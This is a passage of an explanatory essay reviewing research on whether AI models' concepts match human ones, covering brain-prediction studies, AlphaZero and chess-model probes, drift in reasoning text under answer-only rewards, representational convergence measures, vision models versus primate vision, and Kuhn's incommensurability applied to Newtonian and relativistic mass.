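The words came from eight stories that one speaker told during magnetoencephalography, a brain scan that records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Another 22 people listened to the recordings during the same kind of scan. Hong and colleagues used the ratings to estimate which part of the speaker's brain activity followed each dimension, then tested how well that part predicted the listeners' activity. Every model's ratings worked about as well as the human ratings.

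Two sets of ratings can predict brain activity equally well while explaining different parts of its variation, so the researchers also measured overlap. If human ratings alone explain 8% of the variation, and adding a model's ratings raises this to 10%, the overlap is 0.8. Overlap rose with the models' rank on every dimension except emotion and causality, and it was lowest for emotion. It therefore rose for animacy, although the animacy ratings themselves had not clearly improved.

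Five models is a small sample for measuring the effect of scale, especially since four came from one company and the sizes are outsiders' estimates. DeepSeek-v3, ranked second smallest, had one of the two highest overlaps. Low overlap on emotion means that the models' ratings predicted some of the listeners' brain activity that the human ratings did not. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models misunderstand emotion, since the average of 20 people's ratings may have left out something about emotional words that listeners respond to.

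### Knowing a distinction and using it

A model that rates words as people do may have learned which distinctions people draw without using those distinctions itself. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested for this by giving 21 models two kinds of task.

In one task, the models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting or a feeling of awe. Another model sorted the answers into four types: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and purely verbal associations. The researchers checked whether each type came up for the same words in the models' answers as in people's. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, while the correlation between two groups of people should be about 0.97. Models gave more verbal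 associations than people did and mentioned feelings less. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

Larger models did no better. Gemma 3 scored 0.27 with 4 billion parameters and 0.20 with 27 billion. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.37, ahead of the much more capable GPT-5.4 at 0.30.

The human answers came from a study of German words, which the researchers used in English translation, so translation may explain some of the gap. The sorting explains little of it, because sorting three models' answers by hand hardly changed their scores. On a second set of abstract words, with different categories, the best model scored 0.36 and people scored 0.91. Training models as helpful assistants may also encourage dictionary-like answers, in which case the gap would partly reflect how the models answer rather than their concepts.

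In the other task, the models rated 751 English nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, morality and time. Here the best model's average correlation with people was 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues give two estimates of the highest score to expect, 0.89 and 0.78, and by the lower one the best model is almost there. Larger models did much better on the five sensory dimensions, but not consistently better on the motor one:

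| Models compared | Sensory correlation, smaller to larger model | Motor correlation, smaller to larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 and 27 billion parameters | −0.09 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | −0.16 to 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.50 |
| Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion | 0.32 to 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.38 |

These Llama and Qwen models take only text as input, so text must contain a good deal of information about what things look, sound and feel like. Blind people's knowledge of colour suggests the same. The motor result is less secure, because it rests on a single dimension, how strongly a word relates to one's own movement. Scores for feelings and social content changed less with size, mainly because most small models already did well. That may partly explain why emotion ratings did not clearly improve with size in the study by Hong and colleagues.

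The models also encoded some of this information even though it was missing from their answers. Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features inside two smaller Gemma models that correlated with the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8 on most dimensions. They found such features even for the sensory dimensions, on which the models' answers were poor. When the researchers artificially activated a feature linked to social content, the model listed more social properties.

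Models therefore seem more reliable at learning from human text which distinctions people draw than at learning when people rely on them. Shani and colleagues similarly found that models matched broad human categories but not people's sense of which members are typical.

### Human concepts in a program that saw no human games

In language models, it is hard to tell whether human concepts come from the human data or would have appeared anyway. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looks inside the model for concepts that human players use.

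They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many concepts in each position. Some concepts were terms from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. Another 116 were their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each layer of AlphaZero's network, they trained a probe to estimate a concept's value as a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 activity values, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. They scored the numerical concepts on new positions by

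r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average),

so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.

Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an r² above 0.75 by the tenth of the network's 20 layers, once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Early in training, the r² had been very low. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and did so more accurately in deeper layers. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to find at any stage.

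A learner can acquire many human chess concepts without human data. AlphaZero had the same rules and aim as human players, so this fits the view that learners converge under shared conditions. For example, it would be hard to play well without noticing a threat to the queen. But probes don't test whether the network uses a concept, and McGrath and colleagues accept that the network may represent something that only correlates with the human concept.

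AlphaZero also went beyond human concepts. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues found features in its games that were absent from human games, and they taught some of its concepts to grandmasters. The same network can evidently contain both human concepts and unfamiliar ones.

### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, were more pessimistic about another strong chess program, a transformer with 270 million parameters. They concluded that the representations that win games differ from those that match human thinking. They looked for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In early layers, their probes could tell positions with a concept from positions without it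 up to 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50–65%, close to guessing.

This program had more human input than AlphaZero. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained it on positions from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. For each legal move, it learned to predict the engine Stockfish 16's estimate of the chance of winning, rather than which move the player chose. People had also indirectly influenced those estimates, because Stockfish 16's evaluation network had learned from an earlier version of the engine that used human rules of thumb. Still, people influenced this program's training much less directly than they influence a language model's.

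The fall in accuracy may have a less dramatic explanation. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar fall in AlphaZero for threats and for the balance of pieces. They suggested that the network had either used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read. The 270-million-parameter program's final output is a choice among 128 ranges of winning chance, which takes at most 7 bits. Its last layers therefore don't need to keep the reasons for the choice, just as a person's estimate of White's chances doesn't include the reasons for it, such as a knight outpost.

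Lomasov and colleagues write that the program becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable, but they compared layers of one trained program rather than weaker and stronger programs. Comparing a program at different stages of training is a better test. As AlphaZero trained and improved, many human concepts became easier to find in it, although some became harder to find in its last layers.

They also tested the concepts in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings don't help. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on 240 Chess960 positions. The paper describes the drop as 10–20%, but its results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points. The network's versions of these concepts therefore seem to depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces, but most of what the probes had learned still worked.

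### Written reasoning when only the answer counts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no direct reason to keep that reasoning in ordinary language. Let x be a question, z the written reasoning and y the correct answer. The expected reward on that question is the probability that model π gives the correct answer,

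π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) π(y | x, z),

where the sum covers every possible reasoning text. Plain English and private shorthand earn the same reward if they lead to the correct answer equally reliably.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between human language and the model. This is the number of extra bits needed to encode text people would write if the encoding uses the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. They prove that rewarding a model only for its answers sets no upper limit on drift. Training it to imitate a fixed set of worked solutions does set a limit, because a model that drifted too far would predict those solutions badly.

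They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, and conclude that more readable reasoning must come at the expense of performance. The theorem doesn't establish that much, because this measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. A model writes exactly the reasoning they would, but gives the wrong answer only once in a million attempts. Its drift is

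0.9 log₂(0.9/0.999999) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.000001) ≈ 1.5 bits,

and this figure would grow without limit if errors became rarer still, even though the reasoning never changed. Capping drift at 1.5 bits would cost this model one error in a million.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that if a model writes human-like reasoning and then correctly answers a problem people usually get wrong, it must be using the words with a different meaning. That is plausible for some hard problems, but the theorem does not quantify the drift that a useful gain in accuracy requires.

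In more direct experiments, they trained three small models on school maths problems, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate worked solutions, with five runs of each kind per model. Other language models then read part of the reasoning, without seeing the question, and guessed which answer it would lead to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after training on rewards than after training on worked solutions. In one example, a trained model wrote about the cost of a dog when it meant the cost of grooming the dog. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

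Sullivan and Koller explain this by how much each model had to learn. On their account, drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. Before training, Qwen already produced the correct answer about 61% of the time, though often without stopping there, and training with rewards raised its accuracy to 79%. Llama went from about 8% to 23% and Gemma from about 3% to 12%. Three models are too few to rule out that other differences between them explain the result.

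The comparison also does not show how much of the gap came from rewards making the reasoning worse and how much from worked solutions making it better. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that imitation training made reasoning more explicit and more varied in wording than the original model's. Settings that added rewards did not preserve this variety.

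That explanation fits one further result less well. Llama and Gemma models trained on rewards were also worse than models trained on worked solutions at following the reasoning of other runs of the same model. The runs had the same starting model, problems and reward, but nothing in training rewarded a shared language, and their language seems to have changed in different directions.

A model's reasoning can also remain readable while becoming a worse guide to its answer. In a pilot study on legal multiple-choice questions, *CLARity* (2025) found that rewarding correct answers raised accuracy while the reasoning became less consistent with the option the model chose.

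### How strange the reasoning of large models becomes

In the discussion under the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours*, one participant quotes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Another cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often made sense in context, so they don't by themselves show that the model was using unfamiliar concepts.

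The participants disagree about whether such drift is normal. Some think it is the default result of rewarding answers, and suspect that companies whose models reason in clear English have trained the reasoning to look that way. Others think o3 is an exception caused by flawed training, since models from many other companies, including some more capable than o3, reason in nearly ordinary English. They object that the first group could explain away any readable model by assuming its developer had intervened. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how each company trained its models.

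Training on results probably moves a model's language away from ordinary usage, but how far depends on how developers train it. One participant reports that o3's repeated phrases appeared mostly during later safety training, while its earlier training on results caused words to shift gradually in meaning. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty designed to prevent this made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance.

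A change in a model's language is also only indirect evidence that its concepts have changed. One participant compares the drifted reasoning to personal shorthand, which nobody else can read even though the thoughts behind it are ordinary. A model could also write clear English while the computation behind it used concepts that have no English name.

### Non-human thinking or new words

David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI agents will learn mainly from their own experience rather than from human data, and will develop non-human ways of thinking. AlphaZero gives this some support, because it found strategies that people had missed. But it also rediscovered much of what people knew, so an agent can learn from experience and still arrive at human concepts. Chess may be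 unusually favourable to such rediscovery, because its rules and aim are fixed and people had studied the game for centuries. An agent that learned from experience in a field people understand poorly would have fewer human concepts to rediscover.

The new words that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recommend might narrow the gap between human and model concepts. Their method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents that word. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied. Later work by Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain such words in ordinary language. Some explanations included words that seemed unrelated to human readers but had a similar effect on the model.

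Length and variety are human concepts, so those demonstrations show people teaching a machine a word. Teaching people a machine's concept is harder, because someone has to learn when the new word applies. That may be feasible for a concept people haven't thought of, such as a pattern on a chessboard. But people would still need a computer to apply the 42-measurement formula that distinguishes male from female retinas, even if they had a word for it.

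## Whether networks grow more alike, and more like us, with scale

If the world determines which abstractions are useful, then as networks improve, those that learn from different kinds of data should come to represent the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is already happening. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. In the hypothesis, pictures and text are the shadows, and networks trained on either are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind them.

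That shared model might not be ours. Networks could become more alike while moving away from people, so likeness to people needs separate evidence.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

- More tasks: each new task rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few.
- More capacity: if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it.
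- A bias to simple solutions: a large network could fit the same data in many ways, but deep networks tend to find simple ones, and the bias may grow stronger with size.

All three are plausible, but each is incomplete. Learners with enough different goals may agree only in the sense that they have all kept nearly all the information. The best representation can also change with capacity, as when a learner with more memory replaced halves with thirds. And what counts as simple may depend on a network's design, and most large networks now have similar designs.

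Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that networks should grow more alike. Suppose bees appear in 5% of scenes, flowers in 10%, and both together in 2%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.5% of scenes. The pair is four times as common as that, so its pointwise mutual information is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A contrastive network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealised world, the similarity such a network assigns to two things equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one description, the pointwise mutual information is the same for pictures and text, so networks trained on either should learn the same similarities.

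Colour provides some support. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in pictures, and again from language models trained on text. Both methods arranged the colours roughly as human perception does.

But real pictures and text don't correspond one to one. A picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues therefore expect networks to converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions made language models match vision models better.

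### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers need pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the k other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption in the language model, and count how many of the neighbours match. With n pictures, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two models' sets of neighbours for item i.

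For example, if k = 2, the vision model's nearest pictures to a photograph of an orange might show a tangerine and a basketball, while the language model's nearest captions might describe a tangerine and a glass of apple juice. One of the two neighbours matches, so the orange scores 0.5. If three other items score 1, 0 and 0.5, the average for all four is 0.5.

The score depends only on which items are near each other in each network. In the earlier gear example, a network that tracks ω + T and ω − T puts every pair of items √2 times as far apart as one that tracks ω and T. Each item therefore has the same neighbours in both networks, and the score is 1. Even a perfect score would not reveal how each network divides its information into concepts.

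Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more visual tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, scoring each pair of models by the average share of an item's 10 nearest neighbors that they had in common. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it tended to match the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

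They also point out that convergence could have social causes. Researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge at all.

### Scores that rise with size

Large networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are large. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways this happens.

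The first involves width, the number of values in a layer's activity. It mainly affects global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once and gives 1 if they match up to a constant factor. Unrelated wide networks can match by chance when researchers test them on few inputs. If the activity in each of two layers varies in about d independent directions, the expected CKA for n randomly paired inputs is about d/(n − 1). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.10 for 100 directions and 0.49 for 500. The chance level for overlap between k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10, however wide the networks are.

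The second involves depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer networks this way gives 144 chances of a lucky match, and comparing two 48-layer networks gives 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each is paired with a random picture, and repeating the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They do this many times and find the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then convert each real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

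Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures. Before the correction, a language model's ability had a correlation of 0.86 with its CKA with the vision models. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For another global measure it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence of convergence on an overall arrangement. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

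Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself can remove a global trend. Suppose two networks match at one pair of layers with a score of 0.60, where chance would give 0.10. Another pair, with more varied activity, would score 0.50 by chance. The best shuffled score will then be about 0.50, so the corrected score is only 0.20. It would have been 0.56 if the researchers had chosen the first pair in advance. If the highest chance level grows faster with network size than the raw score does, the correction can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

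Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. For each family they measured the rank correlation between model size and CKA with the vision models, taking the best pair of layers:

| Language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose the layers in advance, from either the middle or the end of each network, the corrected trend went in the same direction as before in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

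The evidence on both sides is fragile. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few to rule out chance. Correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best one also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted. The results also depend on whether researchers first clip extreme activity values, as Huh and colleagues did. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, skipping this step changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. So the better-supported finding, that neighbour overlap between networks increases with scale, can also depend on clipping.

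### Which structure converges

Neighbour overlap is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences with a measure that is global but ignores exact distances.

They connected all the inputs in each network's representation with lines, starting with the shortest and skipping any line that would close a loop. This produces a minimum spanning tree, which has 1,023 lines for 1,024 inputs. The score is the fraction of lines that two networks' trees have in common. After the same correction for chance, this score rose with model ability much as neighbour overlap did.

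You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or line when the two networks disagreed about its length. When a 10% difference in length reduced the credit to 39%, the networks kept 39% of their local agreement and 35% of their global agreement. When a 1% difference reduced the credit to 37%, they kept less than 6% of either. Stricter scoring necessarily lowered the scores, but it also flattened their rise with model ability. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the inputs are.

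The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always includes the line from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the lines shared by vision and language models were of this kind, so the new score mostly measures the same thing as the local one. Agreement on the remaining lines was better than chance but showed no clear trend with model size.

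The networks seem to disagree about which pairs of inputs are more alike, not just about the scale of the distances. If one network's distances were only a stretched version of another's, both would rank the pairs in the same order. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting the best possible stretching curve, which typically explained only 0.04–0.12% more of the difference than a straight line did.

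### Broad agreement and fine detail

A set of 1,024 pictures is also a very coarse test. If the set contains only two cars, any reasonable network will put them close together. In a set of millions, a vision model may put a car beside others in the same pose, while a language model puts its caption beside captions about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding pictures while keeping k at 10. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million.

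The lower score is still thousands of times higher than chance, but it means the two models shared fewer than one in a hundred close neighbours. Two language models, or two vision models, still agreed strongly on sets of the same size. When Koepke and colleagues raised k to 1% of the set, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds share broad categories but organise the details differently.

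Shi and colleagues object that the fall comes at least partly from a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer together. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, so the two groups disagree less than it seems. But the change of scale doesn't explain why some pairs of models lose more agreement than others. When Shi and colleagues used 64 times as many pictures, the overlap between vision and language models fell by about 90%, from 0.091 to 0.0085. Their fitted trends imply a fall of about 58% for pairs of vision models, and only 4% for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points.

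The language models might have lacked information, since a short caption leaves out most of a picture. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with longer captions but stopped improving at 100–250 words. Vision and language models then agreed on the ranking of all distances between pictures only 51–58% as much as two good vision models did. Within a single class of object, the figure was 77–85%, so vision and language models do share some fine detail.

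Two networks can share a category such as "car" but divide it differently, one by pose and the other by make, so that neither network's subcategories fit within the other's. A person who shares a network's broad categories may therefore still not understand its finer ones.

The match between language models and vision models may also be levelling off as language models become more capable. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured ability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the trend from the older models predicted the newer models' match with vision models less accurately than guessing the newer models' average each time. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well a model predicts text or completes everyday scenarios.

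### Networks that are alike before training

Some similarity between networks has nothing to do with learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They found that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612.

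Usama and Chang didn't correct these scores for chance, and the chance level of CKA is high for wide networks. But neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and its chance level was below 0.01. Usama and Chang suggest that language models start out similar because they share the transformer design, and that training then makes them specialise.

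An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so a high raw score between two language models can't by itself show that they share a model of reality. The result is less of a problem for comparisons between vision and language models, because their inputs are completely different and a shared design should produce much less agreement.

Usama and Chang also asked whether similar representations lead to similar reasoning. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), which is the opposite of what we would expect if models converge because they represent reality correctly.

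Maths was the exception, with models more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. This fits the view that learners converge when only a few solutions work well, although Usama and Chang proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

These findings show that similar representations early in a network don't guarantee similar ones later. The findings are weaker evidence about reasoning, because Usama and Chang didn't compare the steps the models took to reach their answers. Late layers also prepare the next token in each model's own vocabulary, so they could differ even if the reasoning was the same.

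A third experiment looked for shared information that the models don't use. A probe trained to predict one model's correct answers could predict another's with 66% accuracy. Removing the relevant information from a model changed only 5.5% of its answers. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate, so the probe had found little shared information in the first place.

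Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a more general objection. A pattern of activity that usually appears when a network sees a dog might also appear when it sees a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't show whether the pattern represents dogs or "dogs, or horses in poor light". Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't help, because that network may confuse the same things. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the network does with the pattern, as the tests of use and misrepresentation described earlier do.

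### Vision models and primate vision

For a time, vision models seemed to become more like us as they improved. About a decade ago, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects could predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in the same task. More accurate networks generally made better predictions. Huh and colleagues cite this work as a sign that networks and brains are converging because they face similar tasks and data.

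That trend has since stopped, and on some measures it has reversed. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet with their likeness to monkeys or people in three datasets:

| Dataset | What the networks had to match | Where the trend turned |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score, a public benchmark | The responses of inferotemporal neurons in monkeys to whole images | At about 70% accuracy, when the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the responses |
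| Recordings of monkeys looking at different points in photographs | The parts of a picture to which the neurons respond | At TResNet, an image classifier |
| ClickMe, an online game | The parts of a picture that people find important for recognising the object | At an adversarially trained network that explained about half of the variation in the human maps |

For the neurons, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of a layer's activity to each neuron's responses to some images, then tested how well it predicted the responses to others. They scored each network by its best layer. For ClickMe, they found which pixels most affected a network's decision and compared these with the areas players had marked.

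In the second comparison, 111 networks, or 30%, were as accurate as people on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture, and another four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' activity no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues think that the most accurate networks have found ways of classifying pictures that primates don't use. These networks may rely on backgrounds, textures, watermarks or text in the pictures. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data both correlated with a better match to the neurons. Among the more accurate ones, no design or training feature the researchers examined explained which networks matched better.

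The second dataset builds on *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), which tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. A network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as one with 84.9%. These recordings are a narrow sample of vision, with only 95 neurons and 14 pictures per monkey, and the neurons came from areas chosen because they respond to faces. However, three further sets of recordings on Brain-Score, with different images, showed the same decline.

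The decline is not inevitable. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks with an added penalty when the parts of a picture that most affected the network's decision differed from those ClickMe players had marked. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best of the ordinary networks. Because their architectures were standard, Linsley and colleagues blame the decline much more on the usual training methods and data than on architecture.

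Other evidence suggests that networks are becoming more like people. Linsley and colleagues cite repeated findings that, in laboratory tests of object recognition, more accurate networks make decisions more like people's, and that even their errors have become more human. Huh and colleagues cite agreement between networks and people about which pictures look similar. These results are compatible with the decline, because a network can give the same answer as a person while relying on a different part of the picture. The evidence on whether language models resemble people is also mixed.

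Vision models could therefore be growing more like one another and less like us. The two sets of studies used different networks, pictures and measures, so they don't show both trends in the same models. But both could happen if many networks learn from the same internet photographs. If a certain watermark often appears on pictures of a certain object, the networks may all learn to group those pictures by the watermark, while people ignore it and look at the object. In the 2023 experiment, networks moved back towards primate vision when people showed them which parts of a picture mattered.

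## Whether concepts from a different theory can be translated into ours

The similarity scores in the previous section measure whether two networks place the same inputs close together, but not whether a person could put what a network has learned into familiar words or would first have to learn a new way of thinking. Philosophers of science have argued about a similar question since the 1960s, using old scientific theories as examples. Ptolemy's astronomy and Newton's mechanics both predicted a great deal, and later scientists changed the concepts in both. If a machine discovered a better theory of some part of the world, we might be in roughly the position of Ptolemy's followers encountering Copernicus's theory.

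Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that some successive theories are incommensurable, meaning that no common set of terms can express the claims of both without loss. The word comes from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*). Convergent realists, including Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd, held that successive theories in a mature science approach a single truth, and that a successful old theory is a limiting case of its replacement.

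### Two meanings of "planet"

Kuhn and Feyerabend both first used the term "incommensurability" in print in 1962. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn recalled that he used the term more broadly than Feyerabend, but that Feyerabend made more sweeping claims for it. Kuhn later narrowed the idea to words for kinds of things, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet".

For Ptolemy, the planets were the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, which all circled the Earth. Copernicus removed the Sun and the Moon and added the Earth. The two categories share five bodies, but neither contains the other, so they are non-nested. The same is true of {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4}, which come from dividing the numbers 1 to 6 into halves and into thirds.

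Kuhn argued in *The Road Since Structure* that a single working vocabulary can't hold both the Ptolemaic and the Copernican categories of planet, because two kinds may overlap only if one is a species of the other. For example, no dog is also a cat. When biologists met the duck-billed platypus, they had to redraw part of their classification rather than just add another label. Overlap causes trouble because people expect members of a kind to obey the same laws, so if the Sun were a planet in both senses, it would have to orbit itself.

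We can list Ptolemy's seven bodies in modern English, but Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* treats this as adding his term to our language rather than translating it. The paper compares such additions to "grue", the artificial colour word discussed earlier. We can define the old term and use it to explain what Ptolemy thought, but we don't use it to predict anything.

Kuhn's standard for translation is also very strict, since it requires a manual that replaces each sentence with another that is true in exactly the same situations. By that standard, nobody can translate "the cat sat on the mat" into French, because French has separate words for different floor coverings, such as *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, and no French sentence covers exactly the same cases. French speakers still have no trouble understanding what "mat" means. A machine's concept could therefore be untranslatable in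 Kuhn's sense without being especially hard to learn.

### Newton's mass and Einstein's

Mass is the standard test case. In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend argued that mass in Newton's theory is a property of a body alone, but in relativity it is a relation between the body and a frame of reference, the point of view from which someone measures its motion. The measured values agree at low speeds, but Feyerabend denied that they therefore measure the same thing.

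He was thinking of what physicists call relativistic mass, γm, where m is a body's mass at rest, v is its speed, c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). A body moving at 60% of the speed of light has a γ of 1.25, so its relativistic mass is a quarter more than its rest mass.

Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, replies that relativity has no need of this quantity. Einstein himself advised against it in a 1948 letter. A body's energy E and momentum p both depend on the frame of reference, but the combination

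m²c² = E²/c² − p²

is the same in every frame. Rivadulla concludes that "mass" has referred to the same property all along. The momentum of a body is γmv in relativity and mv in Newton's theory, and since γ approaches 1 at low speeds, Newton's formula is a limiting case of Einstein's.

That answers Feyerabend's complaint about frames, but Kuhn had another one, which is that Newton's mass is conserved while Einstein's can turn into energy. Suppose two 1 kg lumps of clay fly towards each other, each at 60% of the speed of light, and stick together. In Newton's theory the total mass is 2 kg throughout. Relativity offers three quantities that might be called the total mass:

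| Quantity | Before the collision | After it | Property of Newton's mass that it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest masses of the separate bodies, added up | 2 kg | 2.5 kg | It is not conserved |
| Mass of the whole system, from the formula above | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg | It is not the sum of the parts' masses |
| Relativistic masses, added up | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg | It depends on the observer (3.125 kg for someone moving alongside one lump) |

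Newton's mass is conserved, additive and the same for every observer. No quantity in relativity has all three properties. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed in 1973 that Newton's word "mass" referred partially to rest mass and partially to relativistic mass. John Earman replied that the evidence favours rest mass, and Rivadulla agrees. That seems right for a single body, but for colliding lumps one has to give up one of the three properties Newton took for granted.

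At everyday speeds the choice hardly matters. If the lumps approached each other, each moving at 200 metres per second, all three totals would agree to within a billionth of a gram. So the old concept corresponds to several new ones, which differ noticeably only under conditions that Newton never observed.

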